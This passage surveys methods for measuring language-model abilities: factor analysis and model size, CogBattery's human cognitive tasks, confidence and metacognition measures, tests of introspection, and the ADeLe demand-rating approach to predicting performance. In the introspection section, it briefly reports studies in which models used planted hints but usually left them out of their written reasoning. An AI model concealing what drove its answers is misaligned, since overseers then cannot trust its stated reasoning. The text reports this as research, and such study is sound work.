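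How well a model's score on one test predicts its score on another depends on the correlation between the tests. If the correlation across many models is $r$, knowing the first score reduces the typical error in predicting the second to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from always guessing the average. For example, if scores on the second test typically differ from the average by 20 points, the typical error becomes $20\sqrt{1-r^2}$ points.

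| Correlation between the tests | Typical error in predicting the second score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points |
| 0.50 | 17 points |
| 0.73 | 14 points |
| 0.90 | 9 points |
| 0.99 | 3 points |

Even a correlation of 0.90, very high by the standards of psychology, can leave predictions about any one model quite wrong.

Showing that a test measures something specific requires discriminant evidence as well as high correlations. Kearns (2025) applies this to mathematics benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If two of these benchmarks correlate no more closely with each other than with a geography quiz, the scores give us no reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

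### Single and double dissociations

A correlation requires many systems, but one or two can show a dissociation. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of sums right and 40 per cent of spatial puzzles. This single dissociation is weak evidence for two abilities, because the puzzles may be harder. Suppose a second model gets 50 per cent of sums right and 80 per cent of puzzles. If both tests depended on one ability and the puzzles were harder, no model should do better on the puzzles. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, which is much harder to explain with a single ability.

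Some people with amnesia from a brain injury get better at a skill with practice but can't remember having practised it. Burnell and colleagues cite research on such dissociations as evidence that people learn skills and facts separately.

Hou and colleagues found a similar crossover between people and language models on digit span. Models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. With three digits backwards, models were right 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent, so no single scale of difficulty fits both groups. The digits stayed in the models' prompts, so the models only had to copy them in the first task but had to rearrange them in the second.

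Dissociations between machines are easy to produce, which limits what we can infer from them. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on law and another on chemistry, and each copy would do better than the other in its own subject. A tester would then need both a law test and a chemistry test, but this wouldn't show that the models handle law and chemistry by different processes. Contamination can also produce a dissociation if each model has seen the answers to a different test.

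### How size can look like a general ability

To find out how many abilities lie behind a large set of scores, psychologists use factor analysis. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error:

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on test $i$, the $f$s are the factors, and the weights $\lambda$ are the loadings. The error $e_i$ covers anything specific to that test, such as an unusual answer format. Suppose there are two unrelated factors, mathematics and reading, and that all scores are on a standard scale.

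| Test | Loading on mathematics | Loading on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Word problems | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| History passages | 0 | 0.8 |

The correlation between two tests is then the sum of the products of their loadings. For algebra and word problems it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.66, while for algebra and history passages it is only 0.24. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. In an exploratory analysis, the software finds the loadings that fit best and the researcher then names the factors. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests should load on which factor and checks whether the data fit.

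Language models cause a particular problem for this method, because larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose two tests each correlate 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, with each other. With twelve such tests, factor analysis would find a strong general factor, which a researcher could easily call general intelligence.

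If we know how each test correlates with size, we can work out the correlation that would remain among models of equal size:

$$r_{AB\cdot S} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}}$$

With the numbers above, this gives zero. If the two tests had correlated 0.73 with each other instead, it would give 0.25.

### Three attempts to find the factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their sample was only 29 models, all released before February 2023. Kearns notes that the fit was below the usual standard, and that the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Burnell, Hao and colleagues pointed out that the factors depend on which tasks a researcher includes. Their result now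 matters mainly as the first evidence that one number might not be enough to describe a language model.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), used a much larger sample. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose twelve tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence: reasoning about new problems, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

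In Ilić and Gignac's study, all the tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of people. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. The planned model with four abilities failed because it gave some of them negative unexplained variation, which is impossible. After exploring the data, Ilić and Gignac chose a model with the general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

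The human categories fitted the individual correlations badly. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a reasoning test. Its scores correlated at only 0.45 with those on another test in that category, which covered reasoning about quantities, but at 0.82 with those on a test of American history, which they had classed as a reading test.

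The general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters. If each test correlated with size about that closely, the formula above would reduce the average correlation from 0.73 to about 0.62. The number of parameters therefore probably doesn't explain most of the general factor. The amount and quality of training data, which a parameter count leaves out, could explain much of the rest. The twelve tests were also rather alike, which makes a general factor look stronger. All were in text, and none tested spatial ability.

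Kearns tried to separate size from ability within the analysis itself, in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It makes two changes to ordinary factor analysis. First, each factor depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, $n$:

$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k$$

where $w_k$ is how much factor $k$ grows with size and $u_k$ is the part that size doesn't explain. Second, scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as ability increases, because they can't fall far below the guessing rate or rise above 100 per cent.

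Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning problems, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them. In ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. One covered mostly counting and simple formulas, and another reasoning and common sense. The third covered mostly problems with many steps to track, and it was strong mainly in the largest models.

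The comparisons in Kearns's thesis don't quite support its conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. An analysis with the S-shaped curve but no size term produced almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the split was mostly due to the curve. Removing the effect of size from the scores reduced their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. The new factors predicted scores on unseen problem sets with less error on average than an older method, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.637).

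These results are a good reason to check for the effect of size before claiming a general ability. They don't show how many separate abilities remain once size is accounted for. The sample may also be less informative than it looks, because Kearns removed only models with missing results and so may have kept several variants of the same original model.

### CogBattery: 13 human tasks and 54 models

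Benchmarks written for machines may mix several abilities in one score. Psychologists designed many of their tasks to separate these abilities, and Hou and colleagues used 13 of these tasks in CogBattery. They tested 54 open-weight models (models with published parameters) from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span; *n*-back; remembering letters while checking equations |
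| Cognitive control | Stroop; naming a symbol's direction among distracting neighbours; responding to one signal and withholding for another |
| Memory for events | Recalling a word list; rejecting words that only resemble those on a list; remembering who said what |
| Social reasoning | False-belief stories; questions about what one person thinks another thinks |
| Metacognition | Rating confidence in an answer; betting on an answer |

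Hou and colleagues compared the models' results with published human results for each task. They looked at the kinds of error as well as the overall score, because a model can resemble people on one but not the other.

In the *n*-back task, some letters are lures, which match an earlier letter but at the wrong distance. Both people and the models wrongly called lures a match more often than other non-matching letters. Someone who checked only for this effect would have mistakenly concluded that the models behaved like people. In the 2-back task, the models also called 32.8 per cent of ordinary non-matching letters a match, compared with 7.1 per cent for people. They said "match" only 5 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, compared with 37 for people.

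In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green, and has to name the ink colour. In the text version, the models received a word and a separate colour label, and had to give the label. When the word and label matched, the models were right 92.6 per cent of the time and people 97.6 per cent. When they conflicted, people's accuracy dropped only to 92.5 per cent, while the models' dropped to 55.5 per cent. The models answered with the distracting word in 37.6 per cent of those conflicting trials.

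Model size affected the Stroop and 2-back tasks differently. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the Stroop problem had mostly gone, but the excess of false alarms in the 2-back task was still 35 percentage points. With only nine models, that estimate is very uncertain, and the excess could be anywhere from about 10 to 64 points. None of the nine responded when a signal told them to withhold a response, whereas people did so 21.4 per cent of the time. A score for "cognitive control" would therefore have been a poor guide to how well these larger models could keep track of a sequence.

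#### Do the textbook groups predict anything?

Hou and colleagues then looked for dimensions shared by the 13 scores and found two. One accounted for 39 per cent of the variation and correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When they removed the effect of size from every score, it still accounted for 27 per cent. The other dimension contrasted *n*-back and the distracting-neighbours task with betting and word-list recall. It changed considerably when they resampled the model families, so naming an ability after it would be unwise.

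They tested the five groups by leaving out one model family at a time and predicting its models' scores on each task from their scores on the other tasks. They first used only the main shared dimension, then added the model's scores on the other tasks in the same group. If working memory were a distinct ability in models, a model's digit-span score should help predict its *n*-back score beyond what the shared dimension predicts.

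Adding the groups reduced the prediction error by only 3 per cent, with a plausible range from a 6 per cent increase to a 6 per cent reduction. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15 per cent did at least as well as the textbook division. Grouping the tasks by the type of answer they required reduced the error slightly more, by 4.6 per cent, but this result was no more reliable.

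The test was probably sensitive enough to detect groups like those in people. When Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about that strong, the correct division beat at least 95 per cent of random ones in 97 of 100 simulations. Direct comparisons also suggest, though less clearly, that scores group differently in models than in people. Digit span and *n*-back correlated at 0.32 in people but 0.08 in models, while digit span and Stroop correlated at 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models.

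This result is a problem for anyone who gives a model one memory test and reports its "working memory". It doesn't show that models lack distinct abilities, and Hou and colleagues caution that failing to find an advantage is not evidence that the textbook groups are equivalent to random ones. The text versions may also have removed what the tasks in a group had in common. The working-memory tasks no longer share the need to remember digits and letters, because these stay in the prompt, so we have little reason to expect models' scores on these tasks to rise and fall together.

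Another limit is that nobody gave the text versions to people, so some of the differences could come from the changes to the tasks. Each model gave only one answer at each step, and some of the published material may have been in the training data. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so they left out the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the 54 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and those three were the only ones to beat people at telling real *n*-back matches from lures.

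### Metacognition as a case for separate testing

Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time is much more useful if she can tell which cases are in the other 10 per cent. Her accuracy doesn't measure this ability, so metacognition is a good candidate for a separate test.

The usual measure is type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. "Type 2" means that it concerns judgements about answers, not the answers themselves.

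| Question | Result | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 90% |
| 2 | Correct | 80% |
| 3 | Correct | 60% |
| 4 | Wrong | 70% |
| 5 | Wrong | 60% |

There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answers rated 90 and 80 both have higher confidence than either wrong answer, which accounts for four pairs. The correct answer rated 60 has lower confidence than the wrong answer rated 70 and ties with the wrong answer rated 60. A tie counts as half, so the type-2 AUROC is (4 + 0.5)/6, or 0.75. A value of 1 would mean that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 that it did no better than chance.

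This is different from overconfidence. The model's average confidence was 72 per cent and its accuracy was 60 per cent, so it was overconfident by 12 points. Lowering its confidence by 12 points on every answer would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.75. Giving every answer a confidence of 60 per cent would also remove the overconfidence on average, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5, and nobody could use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

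#### Three ways to measure confidence

In CogBattery, models and people answered the same two-choice general-knowledge questions, in French, and rated their confidence. The models were less accurate (65.9 against 72.2 per cent) but more confident (85.9 against 79.3 per cent). Their average AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people, and 47 of the 54 models scored below the human figure.

Hou and colleagues also asked the models to classify strings of letters according to an artificial grammar and to bet one or two sweets on each answer. A system that can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should bet more on the right ones. But 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, was right 86.7 per cent of the time and always bet one sweet.

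Hou and colleagues checked whether the models' bets reflected confidence by replacing the amounts with the letters A and B, and then swapping which letter stood for the larger bet. Thirty of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time under both arrangements. Their bets reflected a preference for a label, so they provide almost no evidence about whether these models had a sense of their own accuracy.

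The third measure was the probability that a model gave to each of the two possible answers to the French questions.

| Measure of confidence | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | AUROC of 0.573 (54 models) | AUROC of 0.714 |
| Probability of the answer | AUROC of 0.763 (41 models) | No equivalent |
| Bet | Same bet every time in 37 of 54 models | No comparable figure |

The middle row covers the 41 models for which Hou and colleagues could read both probabilities on at least half of the items. With a looser rule that included 48 models, the AUROC was 0.705. Under both rules, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers about as well as people's ratings did. Within a typical model, the probabilities correlated only 0.16 with its stated confidence.

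Most of these models therefore had a usable signal of their own accuracy but did not express it when asked. Hu and Levy similarly found that asking a model about grammar reveals less of its knowledge than its probabilities do. But a signal of how strongly a model favours an answer is not enough for metacognition, since a thermostat's reading can also be closer to or further from its threshold. Metacognition depends on whether the system can use the signal, for example to decide when to decline a question. Hou and colleagues cite research in which some models did this, but CogBattery doesn't test it.

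In the nine largest models without built-in reasoning, the average gap from people's AUROC was only about 0.03, with a wide margin of error, so poor verbal confidence may be mostly a weakness of small models. Testing it separately still makes sense, because we would not have known this from the models' accuracy.

### Do models have privileged knowledge of their own states?

A model might give accurate confidence ratings without knowing anything about itself. An obscure question looks hard to everyone, so another model could probably guess that the first would get it wrong. To rule this out, testers look for what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, and nobody else can find out that way.

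Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing a model with an outside observer who has the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) did this with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly say whether its temperature was high or low. In the new test, other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the first model relied on clues in the text that any reader could use, such as strange words, which suggest a high temperature.

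*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues for a less demanding definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. It points to accounts on which people understand themselves partly by applying their theory of mind to their own behaviour. On such a view, a model that works out its temperature from its own sentence is introspecting in a modest sense. Scores for self-knowledge should then rise and fall with scores for understanding others, which testers could check. The stricter definition is more useful for deciding what to test, because we don't need to ask the model about itself if an outside observer can judge its states just as well.

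The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations seemed to have information that its behaviour alone did not reveal. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey also describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

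*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct method, concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, add that pattern to the model while it is working on something else, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because they added the pattern, they know what an accurate report would be and can check that the pattern caused the report. This excludes reports that are true for an unrelated reason. For example, a model may correctly call itself a language model because developers trained it to, without examining anything inside itself.

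*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) re-examined two kinds of evidence for introspection. In one kind of experiment, a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input text did just as well, so the task did not require access to the model's internal states. In the other, a model has to detect whether someone has tampered with its internal activity. The models could not reliably distinguish such tampering from changes to the input.

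The second result suggests that models can detect that something is odd, but not whether the oddity is in the text or in themselves. This ability may be useful, but it falls short of introspection. Researchers have not ruled out that some models have privileged access, and the experiment on predicting hypothetical behaviour still needs an explanation. For now, a model's report about its own workings needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

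### Two lists of abilities

In their framework for Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties for describing a whole system. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting habits). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

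Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take its ten components from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started from a version of the theory with 16 broad human abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

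| | Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | One theory of human intelligence |
| Knowledge | Part of memory | A component of its own |
| Working memory | Part of executive functions | A component of its own |
| Metacognition | A faculty of its own | No component of its own |
| Speed | Measured separately from the faculties | Counts towards the score |
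| Result | A profile compared with a sample of people | A total out of 100 per cent |

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten components 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got the full 10 per cent for two components but nothing for long-term memory storage. The total does not show this, and it depends heavily on how the scores are combined. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5 would have scored zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The underlying theory is well established for people, but it does not determine how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the components or add them up.

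A profile avoids the problem of adding scores together, but it still depends on how its designers divide abilities. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and expect machines to develop abilities that don't fit it. They already list reading text directly as a separate form of perception, since people can take in text only through another sense such as sight or touch. Most of their other divisions come from research on people, and the evidence that these divisions also apply to machines varies.

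| Division | Evidence from machines |
|---|---|
| Being accurate and stating useful confidence | Good: many accurate models state confidence that barely separates right from wrong |
| Reporting a belief and acting on it | Fairly good: models do worse on action, though the tests also differ in difficulty |
| Resisting a distracting word and tracking a sequence | Some: larger models improve at the first but not clearly at the second |
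| Specialist knowledge and reading | Weak: one factor covered both in Ilić and Gignac's data |
| Working memory and cognitive control as groups of tasks | No reliable support in CogBattery |
| Learning skills and learning facts | Borrowed from people |
| Detecting simple visual features and recognising what is in a scene | Borrowed from people |

A division between abilities borrowed from human psychology may still hold for machines. Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning from memory by how each can fail. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has a memory problem. This is a sensible way to diagnose a machine even if the biology of human memory is irrelevant to it. But we need to find machines that fail in one way and not the other before we can treat learning and memory as separate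 abilities in machines.

### When a separate test is worthwhile

A separate test is worthwhile if the two scores come apart by more than chance and measurement error would produce. An unreliable test correlates weakly with everything, so it can look as though it measures something distinctive. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The betting task in CogBattery had a reliability of only 0.515. If it correlated 0.60 with a test whose reliability was 0.87, the corrected figure would be

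$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.515 \times 0.87}} \approx 0.90$$

and most of the apparent difference between the two would disappear.

The separation should also hold among models of similar size and across several model families. A gap that appears only between small and large models could mean that one test is harder, and a gap in only one family could come from a quirk of its training. The evidence is more convincing if some models do better on one test and some on the other than if all models do better on the same test.

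The second score should then improve predictions about models or tasks that weren't used to find the division, as Hou and colleagues required of their groups. Researchers can also base the prediction on how much of each ability a task demands. If a second score never changes a prediction, reporting it separately only makes the results look more detailed.

Deliberately changing one ability provides better evidence than any correlation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to state its confidence, and its type-2 AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.75 while its accuracy stays the same. Type-2 AUROC and accuracy are then clearly separable in that model, however strongly they correlate across other models. If training on one task reliably improves performance on another that looks quite different, the two tasks probably share something that a single test could measure.

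By these standards, some existing tests are redundant. Ilić and Gignac's three knowledge scores, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous subjects, correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so one of them would have been enough to rank those 591 models. One score would not be enough for a model specially trained on medical texts, because most of the 591 models had no such training.

Two abilities that usually go together can still warrant separate tests when mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital that lets a model decide which scans to pass to a radiologist relies on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. Even if accuracy and type-2 AUROC correlated 0.90 across models, the hospital's model could be an exception.

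## Can test results predict performance on new tasks?

A hospital that tests a model on old scans has to decide whether to trust it with new ones. An ability covers a range of tasks, so a score for that ability is partly a prediction about tasks the system has not been tested on. If the system fails at tasks its score implies it can do, the score or its interpretation is wrong.

Average scores are not much use for predicting performance on new tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 per cent of a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. From that figure alone, we would have to give it the same chance of solving every problem in the set, and we could say almost nothing about how it would do on other kinds of problem. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. If we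 know only that an athlete has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts, we can't predict her next jump without knowing how high the bar was. But if we know she can clear two metres, we can roughly predict how she will do at any height.

### Item response theory

Item response theory puts test-takers and test items on the same scale, like the athlete and the bar. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

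$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as items get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. A three-parameter version adds a minimum success rate for guessing. For a test-taker with an ability of 3, the formulas give:

| Difficulty | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.5, with a 25% chance of guessing right |
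|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 62% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 18% | 38% | 39% |

Researchers start with a record of who answered which items correctly, and software estimates the test-takers' abilities and the items' difficulties that best fit this record. This causes problems for prediction because a new item has no difficulty value until enough systems have tried it, and all the values can change when researchers add a new generation of AI systems. In an older variant, the linear logistic test model, researchers calculate an item's difficulty from its features, such as the operations it requires. This works for new items, but the model gives each test-taker only one ability.

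### Rating what each item demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extends this idea to many abilities at once. Its collection of rated items is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The method has five steps.

1. Researchers write a rubric for each of 18 demands, with levels from 0 to 5 or more and three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
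2. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produces 289,944 ratings.
3. The researchers give all the items to the model they want to study. They did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.
4. They estimate the model's ability on each scale. For logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they use only items that demand level 3 in logical reasoning and no more than level 3 in anything else. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.
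5. To make predictions, they train a small program for each model. It takes an item's 19 numbers and estimates the model's chance of success.

The number of hard items in a test affects the ability score less than it affects the average score. On about 3,800 items that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an average score of 62 per cent and an ability score of 4.3. If the researchers had included each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, the average score would have fallen below 40 per cent, but the ability score would still have been 4.3.

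Estimates of ability above 5 are much less certain, because the battery has very few good items that hard. Zhou and colleagues also assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give that assumed point half the total weight when fitting the curve.

In the resulting profiles, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that reason before answering did better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds.

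### How good are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues evaluated their predictions with AUROC, the statistic used earlier for confidence ratings, replacing the model's confidence with the predicted chance of success. They compared their method with a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict success from an item's text, and with a simpler program that averaged numerical representations of the meanings of the item's words.

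On new items from familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels had an average AUROC of about 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned model's. When the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, the AUROC was 0.81 for the demand levels, 0.79 for the fine-tuned model and 0.74 for the word-based program. When they left out whole benchmarks, it fell to 0.75 for the demand levels and much further for the other two.

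The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates. The average gap was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training and testing the program took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

The result for familiar tasks is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o got 98.9 per cent of one set of date calculations right but only 34.4 per cent of a set of Olympiad mathematics problems. If the two sets were the same size, a program that knew only which set each item came from would have an AUROC of 0.86. That knowledge would not help with a benchmark it had never seen, so the AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks is a better measure of the method. This is well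 above chance, but given one item the model got right and one it got wrong, the method ranks them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is for new items from familiar tasks and is not the percentage of correct predictions. Always predicting success would have been correct for 71 per cent of GPT-4o's answers.

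Reasoning models, the newer kind, were harder to predict than GPT-4o. In a version of the method that used only six of the 19 numbers, the AUROC for new benchmarks was 0.81 for GPT-4o but 0.67 to 0.74 for the six reasoning models. This matters because most leading models now reason before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks partly to a lack of very hard items and partly to combinations of demands missing from the training data. They expect a broader set of items to help, which is plausible but still needs testing.

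### What the benchmarks measure

The ratings can also be used to check construct validity. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items' demand for that ability averages at least 2 and has a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the items cover a range of levels. They call it specific if every demand it isn't supposed to measure averages below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria, and six were not sensitive to any of the 18 demands.

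| Benchmark | What its designers say it measures | Demands it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem solving and analytical skills | How unusual the question is |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Finding details in the text |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
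| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logic and abstraction, but also finding details and identifying relevant information |

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A benchmark of only level-4 logic problems would fail the sensitivity test, although it might be very good at distinguishing between strong models. Even so, a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its items require.

The ratings can also explain why results from the same model can support opposite claims about how well language models reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, but 13.3 per cent on the harder part of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these, while a typical problem from the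 harder part of OlymMATH requires around 4 and sometimes 5.

### Who checks GPT-4o's ratings?

These results depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which five of the paper's authors checked. For each scale, three of the five independently rated each of 50 items. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and otherwise used the majority rating. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 is usually considered good.

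This index is fairly forgiving. It compares the variance of the ratings for an item, $s^2$, with the variance expected if raters picked levels at random:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{6^2 - 1}{12} \approx 2.92 \text{ for six levels}$$

If GPT-4o's rating differed from the human rating by exactly one level on every item, $s^2$ would be 0.5 and the index would still be 0.83. GPT-4o's ratings could therefore often be one level off even with an average index of 0.86. In the first table, a difference of one level separated an 82 per cent chance of success from a 50 per cent chance. The raters also admitted that some of the hardest items were beyond their expertise.

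The predictions could also be circular, because GPT-4o rated the items and was one of the 15 models tested. It was the easiest model to predict, but probably not because it gave high ratings to items that were difficult for it. It was also the easiest to predict for the two rival programs, which didn't use its ratings, and the predictions were about as good when Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the items instead. A likelier cause is that they discarded items if two grading models disagreed on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which would have removed noise from GPT-4o's results in particular.

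Prunty and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the *Nature* paper, use the same approach. They reply that the rating model only classifies items according to rubrics written by human experts. They say this partly removes the concern, which seems right. The rubrics limit how far the ratings can reflect the model's own measure of difficulty, but the ratings still depend on how the model interprets what an unfamiliar item requires.

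### Human assumptions about difficulty

The rubrics contain assumptions about what people find hard. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues put an item at level $l$ if about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could solve it, so about one in 10 should solve a level-2 item and one in 1,000 a level-4 item. The demand levels therefore depend on a human population, although, as Zhou and colleagues say, they don't depend on any population of AI systems. They have not yet measured how many people can solve the items and leave that to future work.

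For example, they suggest that the story of Sally and Anne may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Level 4 is supposed to mean that one person in 1,000 can answer the question, but most five-year-olds can answer this one. The levels may still put items in a useful order. But if the same number means different things on different scales, we can't conclude that a model that scores 4 for logic and 3 for social reasoning is better at logic.

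Human difficulty can also be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. Hou and colleagues found that models were better than people at repeating nine digits in order but much worse at reversing three. A scale based on people's success rates would rate repeating nine digits as the harder task, so the models would do better on the harder task than on the easier one. Spatial reasoning may be a similar case. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at items where one demand was at least as high as all the others, spatial reasoning was the only scale on which success did not fall as demand rose. Ability scores are hard to interpret when success does not fall as rated difficulty rises.

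Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if they can imagine many tasks that require a high level of only one of them. They chose this approach so that they don't have to assume that the same abilities go together in people and machines. It avoids some of the problems with human test batteries, but the levels still depend on what people find difficult.

### Does good prediction show that the named ability is real?

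A predictor can be accurate without measuring the abilities its labels name. If GPT-4o gives higher ratings on most scales to any item that looks hard, the ratings will predict failure even if those for "logical reasoning" are unrelated to logic. Zhou and colleagues repeated their predictions with different sets of ratings, which helps to show how much the labels matter.

| Ratings the program could use | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
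|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 abilities and areas of knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, time and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The abilities and areas of knowledge clearly add information, since the predictions in the last row are much worse than the others. But six numbers predict performance nearly as well as 19, so the results don't show that all 18 scales measure something distinct. The most useful scale overall was the one for how much a question requires knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. This is surprising for a set of mostly factual and mathematical questions, and may mean the scale partly captures general difficulty.

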